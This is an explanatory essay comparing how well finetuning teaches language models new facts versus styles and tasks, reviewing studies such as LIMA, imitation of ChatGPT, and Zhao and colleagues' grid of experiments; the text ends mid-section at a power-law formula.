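# Finetuning a language model on new facts versus a style or task: is one really harder?

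## How finetuning works, and the gap to be explained

Finetuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Developers mostly use it to change how a model responds, for instance to make it write in a company's tone or return its answers in a fixed layout. This is called task customisation. Some also use it to teach a model new facts, such as last month's news or the contents of an internal manual, which is called knowledge injection. Practitioners have long reported that task customisation works well and knowledge injection works badly, but researchers disagree about why. Facts may really be harder to train into a model than a style or a task, or the two jobs may tend to differ in other ways that make knowledge injection look harder.

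### From pretraining to a finetuned model

A large language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual stages of training. In pretraining, developers start from random weights and train the network on a large body of text. This produces a base model, which can continue a piece of text but is generally not yet suited to a practical job. Post-training, which includes finetuning, then adapts the base model to a purpose.

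Pretraining uses far more text than finetuning. Developers now often pretrain on trillions of tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model takes as input, according to *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026). A finetuning dataset may hold a few hundred short examples.

In pretraining the model practises one thing, predicting the next token. At each position in a text it receives the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The correct answer is whatever token does follow, as *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) explains, so nobody has to label the data by hand. Training adjusts the weights to lower a number called the loss. *ReMiT* (2026) describes the standard version, the average negative log-likelihood, which for a text of T tokens is:

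L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A token given a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the sum, one given 0.01 adds about 4.6, and one given 1 adds nothing.

Every token counts equally in this formula, even when only a few carry a new fact. In the invented sentence "The match ended in a draw after heavy rain, with 4,312 people watching," most of the text is ordinary English that a pretrained model already predicts fairly well, and only the few tokens of "4,312" carry the attendance figure. In a sarcastic reply, by contrast, the sarcasm affects word choice from start to finish, so many tokens push the model's weights in the same direction.

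*Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning* (2024) reported measurements consistent with this account. Finetuning shifted the model's preferences for topic and style quickly and used little of its capacity. Factual learning was slow, needed a lot of capacity, and accounted for only a small fraction of the total change in the model's probabilities. But these findings describe training on text in which style is everywhere and each fact is rare. They don't settle the dispute because they don't show what would happen if a fact got as much of the training signal as a style does.

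Supervised finetuning uses pairs, each made of a prompt and the response that the developer wants. The loss is still the next-token loss, usually counted over the response only. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide sets a minimum of 10 examples, reports improvements from 50 to 100, and recommends starting with 50 good ones. It lists the method as best for classification, nuanced translation, content in a specific format, and correcting failures to follow instructions. All four are ways of responding. (OpenAI is now closing this service. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives 6 January 2027 as the date from which even active existing customers can start no new finetuning jobs.)

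Full finetuning adjusts every weight in the model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a very common method that uses fewer computing resources, freezes these weights. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA and trains only the small matrices B and A. If W measures 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B measures 4,096 by 16 and A measures 16 by 4,096, so together they hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as W.

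*LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA performs much like full finetuning as long as the dataset is not too large for the number of LoRA parameters, and that most post-training falls within that range. So LoRA's limited capacity is probably not the main reason small finetuning runs teach facts poorly, though it could matter when there are many thousands of facts.

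Continued pretraining is further training on plain documents, usually on far more text than ordinary finetuning uses. It keeps the pretraining objective and needs no prompts or model answers, so it is the obvious choice for someone who wants a model to learn the contents of a set of manuals. Its record is mixed, however. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) reports that earlier studies found it hard to teach a model sparse or recent facts this way.

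### Information in the weights and information in the prompt

All of these methods change the weights, but in-context learning leaves them unchanged. The user puts information or examples in the prompt, and the model uses them when it answers, as when someone pastes in a match report and asks for the attendance. The effect lasts only as long as the text stays in the prompt.

Retrieval automates the pasting by using a search system to find relevant text and place it in the prompt before the model answers. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) treats this as one of the two main ways to get correct answers about new knowledge. The documents stay outside the model, so it doesn't have to be trained on them.

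To find out whether training has put a fact into the weights, a tester has to ask a closed-book question, which is one with no source text in the prompt. This is much harder than the same question with the source attached, because the model must have stored the fact and must also recall it from the wording of the question alone.

### Facts, styles, tasks and skills

"Facts versus style" is shorthand, and it helps to separate four things that a developer might want to train.

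A fact is a piece of content that the model could not infer from what it has already learned. A training example might pair the question "When did the Tarn Bridge open?" with the answer "1987" (the bridge is invented). A model that did not learn the date from this example could not learn it from the rest of the data.

A style can be applied to any content. To teach a model sarcasm, a developer might train it on a question about how long to boil an egg, paired with a correct but sarcastic answer. The developer wants the model to be sarcastic on any topic, including unrelated ones such as tax law.

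A task behaviour is a rule for responding to an input, such as labelling a customer's email with the single word "refund", "delivery" or "complaint". The model can usually interpret the email before finetuning, but has to learn which response the developer wants.

A new skill is a procedure that the model could not carry out before. Suppose a developer invents an operation written a ◊ b, which means "multiply a by b, then add b", and trains on examples such as 7 ◊ 3 = 24. The proper test uses pairs of numbers not seen in training, because a model that has only memorised the examples will fail on them. *MixSD* (2026) similarly uses separate artificial datasets for recalling facts and for learning arithmetic functions.

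A skill fits neither of the usual categories, because it has to carry over to new inputs, as a task does, but also contains something the model did not have, as a fact does. If skills also turn out to be hard to train, then the difficulty comes less from facts themselves than from learning anything new.

Test scores can also fail to separate these categories. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* warns that supervised finetuning may mix up learning the facts with learning the pattern of the task. A model that does better on a quiz after training on quiz questions may have learned the answers or what quiz answers look like.

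### Ten tones and 259 articles

Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) show the gap most clearly in *From Style to Facts*. They finetuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on tones and, separately, on recent events. Both runs used LoRA and lasted 40 epochs, or full passes through the training data.

For the tones, they had a language model write short conversations between a user and a chatbot about everyday matters such as a film, a hobby or something that had happened that day. The model then rewrote only the chatbot's side in ten tones: formal, informal, humorous, optimistic, pessimistic, disinterested, sarcastic, melancholic, condescending and sycophantic. This produced 500 to 700 dialogues for each tone, with the sets differing mainly in tone. After training, they used a language model as a judge, giving it a numbered list of outputs and asking it to match each one to its tone.

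The training data for the facts were 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sporting events of 2024. To get exam questions, the researchers asked a language model to imagine someone who claimed to be a time traveller from 2023 with perfect knowledge of weather and sport, and to pick three to five facts from each article that nobody could have known before 1 January 2024. Each fact became a closed-book question, and a language model marked the answers against a key.

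The judge matched the tones with 96.3% accuracy. On the fact questions the finetuned model scored 11%.

The paper's preprint gives 30% as the chance rate for matching tones, which looks like a mistake. If a judge assigns ten outputs to ten tones at random, each output has a one-in-ten chance of being matched correctly, so the judge gets one right on average, or 10%. The judge would get three or more right by chance only about 8% of the time. Correcting the chance rate makes the tone result slightly more impressive and changes nothing else.

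The fair comparison for the 11% on facts is the same model's score on the same questions before finetuning. Its closeness to that 10% doesn't show that the model learned nothing about the events, because the fact questions offered no list of ten options. Blind guessing would score close to zero on an open question about a rainfall total, but it could do a good deal better on a question about which team won.

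Gemini 1.5 Pro is also an old model. Google Cloud's *model versions* page gives 24 September 2025 as the retirement date of its last version. But *Style-Debiased DPO*, from September 2026, still opens with the same complaint, that it is difficult to teach a trained model new knowledge.

### What else differs between the two tests

The gap between 96.3% and 11% may not be due only to the difference between style and fact. The two experiments differ in at least four other ways, each of which could lower the score on facts.

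The most obvious is the amount to learn. Picking one tone out of ten takes about 3.3 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of 10), and the matching test can detect no more than that about any one output. The articles supplied between 777 and 1,295 facts for the exam, at three to five per article. They also contained many facts that were not on the exam, and nothing in the training data marked those as safe to ignore. The training also repeated tones far more often than facts. Over 40 epochs, the model saw 20,000 to 28,000 demonstrations of each tone, each in a different conversation within an epoch. A fact stated once in a single article would appear 40 times, always in the same words.

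The two kinds of information also differ in how exact they have to be. Many different sentences count as pessimistic, but reports on storms and matches are full of figures, dates and names that have to be exactly right. Gemini could also presumably write a pessimistic sentence before finetuning, whereas the exam was designed to cover things that a model from 2023 could not have known. The comparison between style and facts was therefore also a comparison between something familiar and something new.

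The training text also differed. The tone data consisted of conversations, and the tone was also tested in conversation, whereas the event data consisted of encyclopedia articles but was tested with questions. The model had been trained to continue an article about a storm, but its training data included no questions about that storm followed by answers.

Finally, the tests set different standards. In the tone test, an output only had to be easier to recognise as, say, melancholic than the other outputs on the list. A mildly melancholic reply would do, and the judge could work by elimination. In the fact test, the model had to produce the right answer without being given options, which is like requiring one exact sentence in the tone test. If the fact test were as lenient as the tone test, a judge would match ten answers to the events they described, and a model that had learned the articles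 only roughly might do quite well.

The paired experiments therefore show a large gap between two typical uses of finetuning, but they cannot show which of these differences causes it. That requires varying the differences separately, which Zhao and colleagues later did in a much larger grid of experiments.

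## The view that finetuning teaches form and not facts

The oldest explanation for this gap is that finetuning can change how a model expresses itself but is a poor way to add to what it knows. Developers were giving each other advice based on this view by 2023, and in the same year researchers proposed a theory that seemed to explain it.

### From a developer's guide to a slogan

Ted Sanders gave an early version of the advice in OpenAI's developer guide *Question answering using embeddings-based search* (2022). Sanders recommended retrieval over finetuning on documents because finetuning is better for "specialized tasks or styles" and "less reliable for factual recall". Sanders compared finetuning to studying for an exam a week away, since the model may forget details or misremember them, and putting the text in the prompt to taking the exam with open notes.

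The guide is dated June 2022, but OpenAI has revised it since. The passage was public by April 2023, when the programmer Simon Willison quoted it on his blog and attributed it to Sanders.

Sanders was comparing finetuning with prompting, not facts with styles. Finetuning can teach a model a good deal and still work less well than prompting, just as a student can learn a good deal and still do better with open notes. According to *From Style to Facts*, Ovadia and colleagues later found that finetuning helped with recall, but retrieval helped much more.

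The slogan comes from Kadous and Hakhamaneshi's *Fine tuning is for form, not facts*, a 2023 blog post for the AI infrastructure company Anyscale. Customers kept asking whether Anyscale supported finetuning, but they really wanted better answers in their own field. Kadous and Hakhamaneshi recommended finetuning for jobs such as writing insurance letters in a house style, turning LinkedIn profiles into résumés, or making a model sound like Shakespeare (which had cost them $7). For all of these, a developer can easily collect examples of the desired output. They advised using other methods when a job required concepts that the base model lacked.

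"Form" has to be read broadly here, to include how well a model does a task as well as its tone. In *Fine-Tuning Llama-2* (August 2023), Hakhamaneshi and Ahmad, one of whom co-wrote the slogan, reported that finetuning raised accuracy in all three practical uses they tried, and in some niche cases took the model past GPT-4.

A table in OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (June 2025) lists "emphasizing knowledge already present in the model" as a good use of supervised finetuning and "adding entirely new knowledge" as a bad one, for which it suggests retrieval instead. This advice probably predates the models of 2025, because Coconote's notes on a talk at OpenAI's 2023 developer conference contain the same line. Other practitioners give similar advice. The blog post *Is Fine-Tuning Still Valuable?* recommends finetuning for "syntax, style and rules" and retrieval for up-to-date facts.

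OpenAI has since given developers less reason to finetune for form, too. It told them why it was closing its finetuning service in an email quoted by the software company Tessl: newer models follow instructions and formats much better, so prompting is now cheaper and faster. That is a reason to skip finetuning altogether, but it has no bearing on whether facts are harder to train than styles.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

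The theory came from *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a paper on alignment, which here means training a base model to behave as a helpful assistant. Its superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which of the formats it already knows to use with people. If that is right, a fairly small number of examples should be enough for alignment.

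"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested this view by finetuning Meta's base model LLaMa 65B on 1,000 examples. The researchers took 750 from the web: 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction. They wrote another 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts covered a wide range of subjects, but the answers were all in the style of a helpful assistant.

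Crowd workers then compared the finetuned model, also called LIMA, with other assistants on 300 new prompts. They tended to prefer it to Alpaca 65B, a version of the same base model finetuned on 52,000 examples. They judged its answer at least as good as that of GPT-4, the best model at the time, in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of Google's Bard in 58%. More examples of the same kind didn't seem to help. When the researchers finetuned a smaller LLaMa model on up to 16 times as much Stack Exchange data, ChatGPT's ratings of its answers stayed flat.

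The most persuasive result is that adding 30 longer dialogues to the training data made the model much better at conversation. The original 1,000 examples each had only one question and one answer, and the model trained on them failed on 15 of 42 turns in trial conversations. With the 30 dialogues added, it failed on 1 of 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty dialogues can hardly teach a model to converse from scratch, so it must already have had most of the ability.

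LIMA is good evidence that a model can learn form from little finetuning data. But Zhou and colleagues never tried to teach their model a new fact, so their results don't show that finetuning fails to teach facts. They also evaluated the model mainly by asking people which answers they preferred, and people can prefer an answer without checking whether it is true.

### Copying ChatGPT

In the same month, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Developers were finetuning small open models on ChatGPT's outputs, and some claimed to have nearly matched it. Gudibande and colleagues finetuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters in this way, on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

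More specific measurements gave different results. The last row of the table is for the 13-billion-parameter model on Natural Questions, which tests factual knowledge about subjects covered in Wikipedia.

| Measure | Before finetuning | After finetuning | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list where ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Has an authoritative tone | 57% | 98% | 98% |
| Score on Natural Questions | 20 | 15 | 31 |

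The finetuned models picked up ChatGPT's manner almost completely, but none of its advantage in factual accuracy. This result is weaker support for the slogan than it looks, although it is the one defenders most often rely on. The researchers had not chosen the training conversations to cover the test questions, and a model can't learn who sang a song from conversations that never mention it. They showed that copying a model's style doesn't transfer its knowledge, but they did not check whether their models had learned the facts in the conversations.

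The fall from 20 to 15 may reflect a change in how the model answers rather than a loss of knowledge. Natural Questions counts an answer as right only if it matches the expected wording, so a model that has learned to reply in chatty paragraphs could lose marks for correct answers. Gudibande and colleagues themselves suspected a mismatch between the conversational training data and the tests.

Another of their experiments seems to point the other way. They had ChatGPT write about 6,000 short factual questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, and trained on those instead. The larger model's score rose from 20 to 27 and the 7-billion-parameter model's from 17 to 22. Some of this gain could be new knowledge, but more of it probably came from learning to give the brief answers that score well on the test, using facts the models already had.

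Gudibande and colleagues interpreted their overall results as showing that finetuning is a lightweight way to train a model to extract knowledge it already has, an idea they credit to John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. They suggested that developers might want to keep new knowledge out of finetuning data because it could teach the model to guess. Gekhman and colleagues later tested this risk.

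### Why a style would be easier to train

A plausible mechanism also supports this view. Pretraining data includes sarcastic reviews, legal letters, sermons and much else, so a pretrained model can already write in many styles when prompted. A developer who wants sarcasm therefore only needs finetuning to make it the default.

Training examples that share a style reinforce one another. Five hundred sarcastic dialogues about 500 different subjects all push the weights towards sarcasm. The details of each subject push the weights in different directions, and these effects partly cancel out, so the model mainly learns the sarcasm.

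Unlike a style, a new fact isn't something the model has already learned, and the other finetuning examples don't help to teach it. It also takes up only a few tokens. LIMA's 1,000 examples came to roughly 750,000 tokens, so a four-token fact stated in one of them would make up about one token in 190,000.

Kirstain, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *A Few More Examples May Be Worth Billions of Parameters*, came close to this argument two years before LIMA. They found that a few hundred more labelled examples helped a lot with classification, multiple choice, and questions whose answer was in a supplied passage, but that more examples did not help with open questions. They hypothesized that a strategy for solving a restricted task carries over from one example to the next, whereas an open question requires the model to recall one specific thing.

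Later work also fits this view. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites findings that alignment mostly affects the first few tokens of a response and the tokens that mark its style. This isn't strong evidence, though, because alignment data is largely meant to change style.

Even if this mechanism is right, it doesn't make facts unlearnable. A developer could restate one fact in 500 different examples, and the fact would then get as much reinforcement as sarcasm does. The only remaining difference would be that the model was already familiar with sarcasm. The mechanism explains why models learn facts poorly from ordinary finetuning data, which supports a rule of thumb but not a claim about the limits of finetuning.

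### Romeo and Bob

Kadous and Hakhamaneshi offered a small experiment in support of their slogan. They had already finetuned a 6-billion-parameter model on tiny-shakespeare, a small collection of Shakespeare's text, to make it write like him. They then replaced every "Romeo" in that text with "Bob" and finetuned again to see whether the model would learn that Juliet loved Bob.

The test used two unfinished passages. In one, Juliet was in love with someone whose name starts with R, and the passage ended with "His name was". The other was the same except that the name started with B. The model completed each passage five times. For R, it wrote "Romeo" four times and once wrote that it had forgotten. For B, it wrote "Barnardine" four times and "Benvolio" once, both names from Shakespeare's plays, and never wrote "Bob".

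The completions did sound like Shakespeare ("Juliet, thou hast good luck"). A single finetuning run had produced the style without the new fact, which illustrates the slogan that finetuning teaches form and not facts.

This experiment is a poor test of that view, however. Juliet's love for Romeo is mentioned so often in English writing that it presumably appeared many times in the pretraining data. The model therefore had to overwrite a well-learned fact, which is harder than adding one that contradicts nothing it has learned. A fairer test would use an invented character who doesn't appear in the pretraining data.

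The passage about R is also nearly useless as evidence. It calls for a name beginning with R, and "Bob" does not begin with R, so even a model that had fully learned the change might reasonably answer "Romeo". The remaining evidence is five completions of one sentence.

Those five are weak evidence. The training text was a play script, so the model had to work out from dialogue that Juliet loved Bob and then say so in modern prose. Kadous and Hakhamaneshi didn't report trying other wordings, or prompting the model with a line from the altered play, which it might have continued correctly. They also used only one small dataset and one model, which was small even for 2023. At most, this shows that a light finetuning run can change a model's style while leaving a very well-established fact in place.

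### The objection from larger datasets

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) challenged the theory in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They suspected that LIMA's improvement had levelled off because Zhou and colleagues had measured chat quality, which is mostly a matter of style. So they finetuned Llama and Mistral models on mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-hop questions, with datasets of 100 to about 10,000 examples, and scored the results on standard benchmarks.

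Performance kept rising with more examples, roughly following a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), where P is accuracy, D is the number of examples and b is a constant for each model and task. Under this law, every doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by the same factor. If b were 5, for instance, a doubling would multiply accuracy by about 1.15, raising a score of 40% to 46%. The law has to fail eventually, because accuracy can't exceed 100%, but the results don't show the early plateau that LIMA would suggest.

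They then sorted the models' mistakes on mathematics and multi-hop questions. Training on 100 examples fixed most formatting errors, while reasoning errors kept falling as the dataset grew to 1,000 examples and beyond. So the theory was right about style, but models that had learned the right style still got many answers wrong, and more finetuning helped.

Preference ratings can easily hide a large difference in accuracy. Raghavendra and colleagues finetuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA-trained model scored 14.7% on a mathematics benchmark, and the mathematics-trained model scored 46.5%. But when GPT-4o judged their answers to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers 84.4% of the time and the mathematics-trained model's 0.24%.

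They also tried to teach new facts, which Zhou and colleagues had not done. They collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3 8B's knowledge ends, and wrote a direct question and a multi-hop question about each. For example, Miley Cyrus had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. The direct question was which artist had that song, and the multi-hop question was who the artist's father is. The training examples paired each direct question with a statement of the event and the answer.

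Before this training, the base model answered 8 of the 100 direct questions correctly, and afterwards 65. Its score on the multi-hop questions rose from 12 to 37. A copy that had first been trained on multi-hop reasoning with older material reached 81 on the direct questions and 55 on the multi-hop ones, but it had also started higher, at 32 and 27, so some of the answers may have been guessable. When the researchers instead trained the base model on the events as plain text, it answered only 35 direct questions and 16 multi-hop ones correctly.

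Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) defend the hypothesis against the power law in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. In their version, a pretrained model needs only a little added information, often just a few kilobytes, to do well on many complex tasks. They argue that the hypothesis never required a few examples to bring a model to its best possible score. The last few points may take far more information even if most of the ability came from pretraining.

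This is a fair reply, but it weakens the hypothesis. Vergara-Browne and colleagues choose not to set thresholds for how much information counts as little or what score counts as good, so it is hard to say what result would refute it. They also tested mathematics, translation and instruction following, but not the learning of new facts. Like LIMA, their work supports the claim that form and familiar tasks are easy to teach, but leaves open whether facts are hard to teach.

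The news experiment is harder for defenders of this view to answer. They can point out that the model had trained on the same direct questions used in the test, so its score of 65 may reflect little more than memorised replies. The much lower multi-hop score also suggests this. But a model that can correctly answer who had the most-streamed song of 2023, and could not before, has learned a fact in at least a minimal sense. If the slogan means that finetuning cannot teach facts at all, this result contradicts it, but it does not contradict Sanders's milder claim that finetuning is "less reliable for factual recall".

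## The view that facts and style are learned in the same way

The rival view is that facts are not inherently harder to teach by finetuning than style. It holds that both are information that training can put into a model's weights, and that facts get worse results only because developers tend to teach many of them at once, from unsuitable text, and then test them more strictly. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab, who ran the tone and Wikipedia experiments, make this case in *From Style to Facts*. They call the split between task customisation and knowledge injection "a distinction without a difference", and they finetuned nearly 700 models to find out what explains the gap in results.

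### From British English to the World Cup

The argument for this view starts from the difficulty of defining the two separately. Task customisation could count as a kind of knowledge injection, because teaching a model a task means giving it knowledge about the task. Knowledge injection could also count as a kind of task customisation, because teaching a model a fact means getting it to respond as though the fact were true.

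Zhao and colleagues then link the two with a chain of things that a developer might train a model to do:

1. Write in British English.
2. Write as if you were British.
3. Act as if you were an athlete playing for England at the World Cup.
4. Act as if England won the 2025 World Cup.
5. Know that England won the 2025 World Cup.

The first item is clearly a style and the last is clearly an invented fact, but each item differs only slightly from the one before it. If finetuning works for the first and fails for the last, it must stop working somewhere in between, and the words "style" and "fact" don't help to find where.

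A series of small steps from style to fact can't prove that the two are alike, just as a person can go bald even though losing one hair never makes anyone bald. The series does make a sharp jump in the difficulty of finetuning between style and fact less likely. If the difficulty increases, it probably does so gradually, along with something that researchers can measure.

A single fact can contain as little information as a style. Naming the winner of a 32-team tournament takes 5 bits, which is roughly what Zhao and colleagues estimate for a tone. In this comparison, the amount of information differs too little to explain why one would be harder to learn.

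The lessons do differ in how often they matter. British spelling affects almost every reply, whereas the World Cup result matters only when a user brings up the World Cup. The model's starting point also differs, because it has read a great deal of British English and nothing about this victory. Someone who thinks facts are harder to train can accept the whole chain and argue that these two differences make them harder.

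The last step is also open to dispute. Zhao and colleagues equate acting as if England won with knowing that England won. But an actor can play a winning captain without believing in the win, and a model could state the result when asked but ignore it in every other answer. Whether acting and knowing are the same here depends on how many kinds of question the trained model can handle, which is one reason Zhao and colleagues tested each model in several ways.

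### The grid

The tone and Wikipedia experiments differed in many ways. To separate the effects of these differences, Zhao and colleagues ran a grid of experiments that varied five features of the training and tests.

| Feature | Settings |
|---|---|
| Number of facts | 20, 200 or 4,000 |
| Kind of fact | Numerical, categorical or emotional |
| Subject of the facts | A real entity, a fictional entity, or a persona for the model to adopt |
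| Training format | Question-answer pairs, longer conversations, role-play, articles or reasoning problems |
| Test | Direct question, conversational question, role-play question, blank to fill in an article, article to complete, or reasoning problem |

The real entities came from short Wikipedia articles about people, places, foods, companies, plants and animals, but the facts about them were invented. Zhao and colleagues chose subjects with short articles because it is easier to make up a fact about an obscure subject without contradicting something well known. They then wrote a fictional counterpart for each real entity. For example, the counterpart of Gottfried Dienst, the Swiss referee of the 1966 World Cup final, was a Swiss referee named Gotthard Dietrich. The personas were characters such as Leif, a park ranger at Yosemite.

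A typical numerical fact is that Dietrich issued 317 yellow cards during his career. A categorical fact about Leif is that he specialises in information on high-elevation trails. An emotional fact, roughly the closest type in the grid to a style, is that he talks about Yosemite in an energetic and enthusiastic tone.

The training formats present the same facts in different ways:

- In a question-answer pair, the user asks for the fact and the model states it.
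- A longer conversation places a similar exchange among other turns.
- In role-play, the user addresses the entity, and the model answers in character.
- An article covers many facts in continuous prose. In the published sample, a user asks about a shrub and the model replies with two paragraphs containing more than a dozen figures.
- In a reasoning problem, the user asks about something else and the model brings in the fact on the way to its answer.

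The paper's count of more than 4,000 finetuning experiments refers to tests, not training runs. Nearly 700 models were each evaluated on all six tests, for about 4,200 combinations. The models were versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash, trained with LoRA.

Nearly all of these runs used small datasets. Five formats, three kinds of fact and two kinds of entity make 30 combinations, and Zhao and colleagues built ten datasets of 20 facts for each. The personas, which had only one format, add another 30 datasets. That leaves about 20 of the roughly 350 datasets for the larger sizes, so the grid is much better evidence about teaching a model 20 facts than about teaching it 4,000.

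### Keeping the comparisons fair

Each entity had 40 facts of each kind, arranged in 20 pairs of contradictory facts. In one pair, Dietrich issued either 317 yellow cards or 305. For each dataset, the researchers picked one fact at random from every pair. A model could not infer their choice from general knowledge, so a correct answer was fairly good evidence that it had learned from the dataset.

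This works better for numbers than for feelings. One invented character, a home baker, feels either "a profound sense of satisfaction" or "a surge of exhilaration" when her dough rises perfectly. An untrained model asked how she feels might well guess satisfaction and would be right about half the time. Some of the success with emotional facts could come from such guesses. Testing an untrained model on the same questions would show how much.

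Zhao and colleagues also fixed the amount of training text, whatever the format, at about 10,000 characters (around 1,700 words) for each fact, such as how many yellow cards a referee issued. A set of 20 facts about one entity came to 200,000 characters. The table below gives the number of examples this made in each format, and the last column gives the number per fact.

| Training format | Examples in 200,000 characters | Examples per fact |
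|---|---|---|
| Question-answer pairs | 777 | 39 |
| Role-play | 677 | 34 |
| Longer conversations | 430 | 22 |
| Reasoning problems | 340 | 17 |
| Articles | 100 | Each article covers many facts |

Datasets with equal amounts of text can repeat each fact a different number of times. If each example covers one fact, training on question-answer pairs repeated each fact more than twice as often as training on reasoning problems. That could explain part of the difference between those two formats, but it is less likely to explain why articles did badly. Even if the average article mentioned only eight of the 20 facts, each fact would come up about 40 times in the 100 articles, roughly as often as in the question-answer data.

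The small runs in the table lasted 100 epochs, so training on question-answer pairs repeated each fact about 3,900 times, compared with 40 times for a fact stated once in the Wikipedia experiment. The grid is evidence that finetuning can teach facts, but a developer who trains briefly on a handful of examples shouldn't expect the same scores.

The remaining control was meant to rule out unanswerable questions as a reason for a finetuned model's failures. The researchers wrote three candidate questions for each fact and gave them to a model that had the fact in its prompt. They kept only the questions that this model answered correctly five times out of five, then picked one at random for the test.

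About 99% of the candidates passed, so the filter removed broken questions but did little to make the six tests equally hard. It also favoured the reasoning tests, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. When a prompt contains a fact about Leif's trails, its presence is a hint that the fact is probably relevant. A finetuned model has to retrieve the fact without that hint.

### Question-answer pairs beat articles

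Models learning 20 facts generally did best when the test resembled the training data. This explains some of the failure in the Wikipedia experiment, where the two differed.

Models trained on question-answer pairs also did well on the article tests, where they had to fill in a missing fact or finish a cut-off article. They even did better on those tests than models trained on articles. Surprisingly, training on articles gave no such benefit. Those models scored fairly low on every test and did especially badly on direct questions.

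Models trained on question-answer pairs scored at or near the top on every test except reasoning. Their scores were the highest in the grid when the test also consisted of questions, with the best close to 100%. They could also answer when a user addressed them as the entity, so they had learned more than one fixed exchange.

The same model that scored 11% on the Wikipedia questions learned invented facts almost perfectly when it had few to learn and saw them as questions and answers. This is the study's best evidence against the stronger form of the slogan, because a method that could only bring out what the model already knew could not have taught it facts that nobody had written down before, such as how many yellow cards Gotthard Dietrich issued.

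The near-perfect scores on direct questions are somewhat less impressive than they look, because the model trained on about 39 questions for each fact and a test question was likely to resemble one of them. Zhao and colleagues warn about this overlap. The conversational and article tests are more demanding in this respect, so the success of question-answer training on those tests is more impressive.

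Jan, Ali and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, that the training format matters a good deal. Models retained 48% of injected knowledge after training on question answering and blank-filling, compared with 17% after training on translation and 20% after training on turning text into a structured data format.

Articles can still be useful. The post *practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* reports that training on many generated documents often implants beliefs that a model then applies in related contexts. The grid shows only that, for a fixed amount of text, articles taught these Gemini models less than question-answer pairs did.

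### Numbers were harder than categories

Models learned numerical facts less reliably than categorical ones across the tests, and the gap was widest when the training data consisted of articles. Emotional facts were usually at least as easy to learn as categorical ones.

The models nearly always produced a number of the right order of magnitude, but they seldom came close to the correct one. When asked how many people had donated to a legal defence campaign, a model answered 912, but the correct figure was 578. It may have learned only that the answer was in the hundreds, or guessed that from the context.

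Zhao and colleagues say they have no convincing explanation for this gap. One possibility is that numbers contain more information. There are 900 three-digit numbers, so picking one takes almost 10 bits, about twice their estimate for a tone. A category may offer fewer plausible answers, and a grader can accept several wordings of it. This can't fully explain the gap, because some of the categorical facts look hard too, such as the Latin name of a fossil found near another fossil. But the study matched facts for information content only within each kind, not between kinds, so this explanation can't be ruled out.

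Whatever the cause, the result fits both views. Zhao and colleagues take it to show that "fact" is too broad a label, since some facts are much easier to train than others. A defender of the slogan can reply that exact figures are common in manuals, news reports and price lists but are never part of a tone.

### Reasoning was weak throughout

In the reasoning tests, models had to use a fact without being asked for it directly. One question was how many miles Leif would cover by hiking half of the trails he knows. A model that has learned that Leif knows 750 miles of trails has to recall that figure, halve it and answer 375.

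Scores on these tests were fairly low whatever the training format. Training on reasoning problems helped most, and question-answer pairs, which worked well elsewhere, did worse. However, models trained on reasoning problems did less well when a user simply asked for the fact.

Some of the reasoning problems were also indirect. In one published training example, a user asks how many individual meetings with Australian parliamentarians a diplomat could realistically aim for in a four-year term. The model calculates that half of parliament would be about 114 people, then mentions that Brenton Browder met 107 parliamentarians and suggests 100 to 110 meetings. The question doesn't mention Browder, and 114 was already a sensible estimate. If the test problems were like this one, a model could have learned about Browder's meetings and still leave them out of its answer because the question didn't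 call for them.

More recently, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) also found in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* that finetuned models memorise new facts quickly but fail to use them in reasoning. This suggests that the weakness is not just a product of these questions or of an old model.

This finding is some evidence against the claim that facts and styles are learned in the same way. A model finetuned to be sarcastic stays sarcastic without a reminder when the topic changes. If a model uses a trained fact only when asked for it, then training has had a different kind of effect, even if the model can easily recite the fact. The grid doesn't settle whether facts and styles differ in this way, because it has no equivalent test for a style.

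### Accuracy fell as the number of facts grew

When Zhao and colleagues raised the number of facts from 20 to 200 and then to 4,000, accuracy fell, roughly as a power law. In symbols:

A(N) ≈ c × N^(−a)

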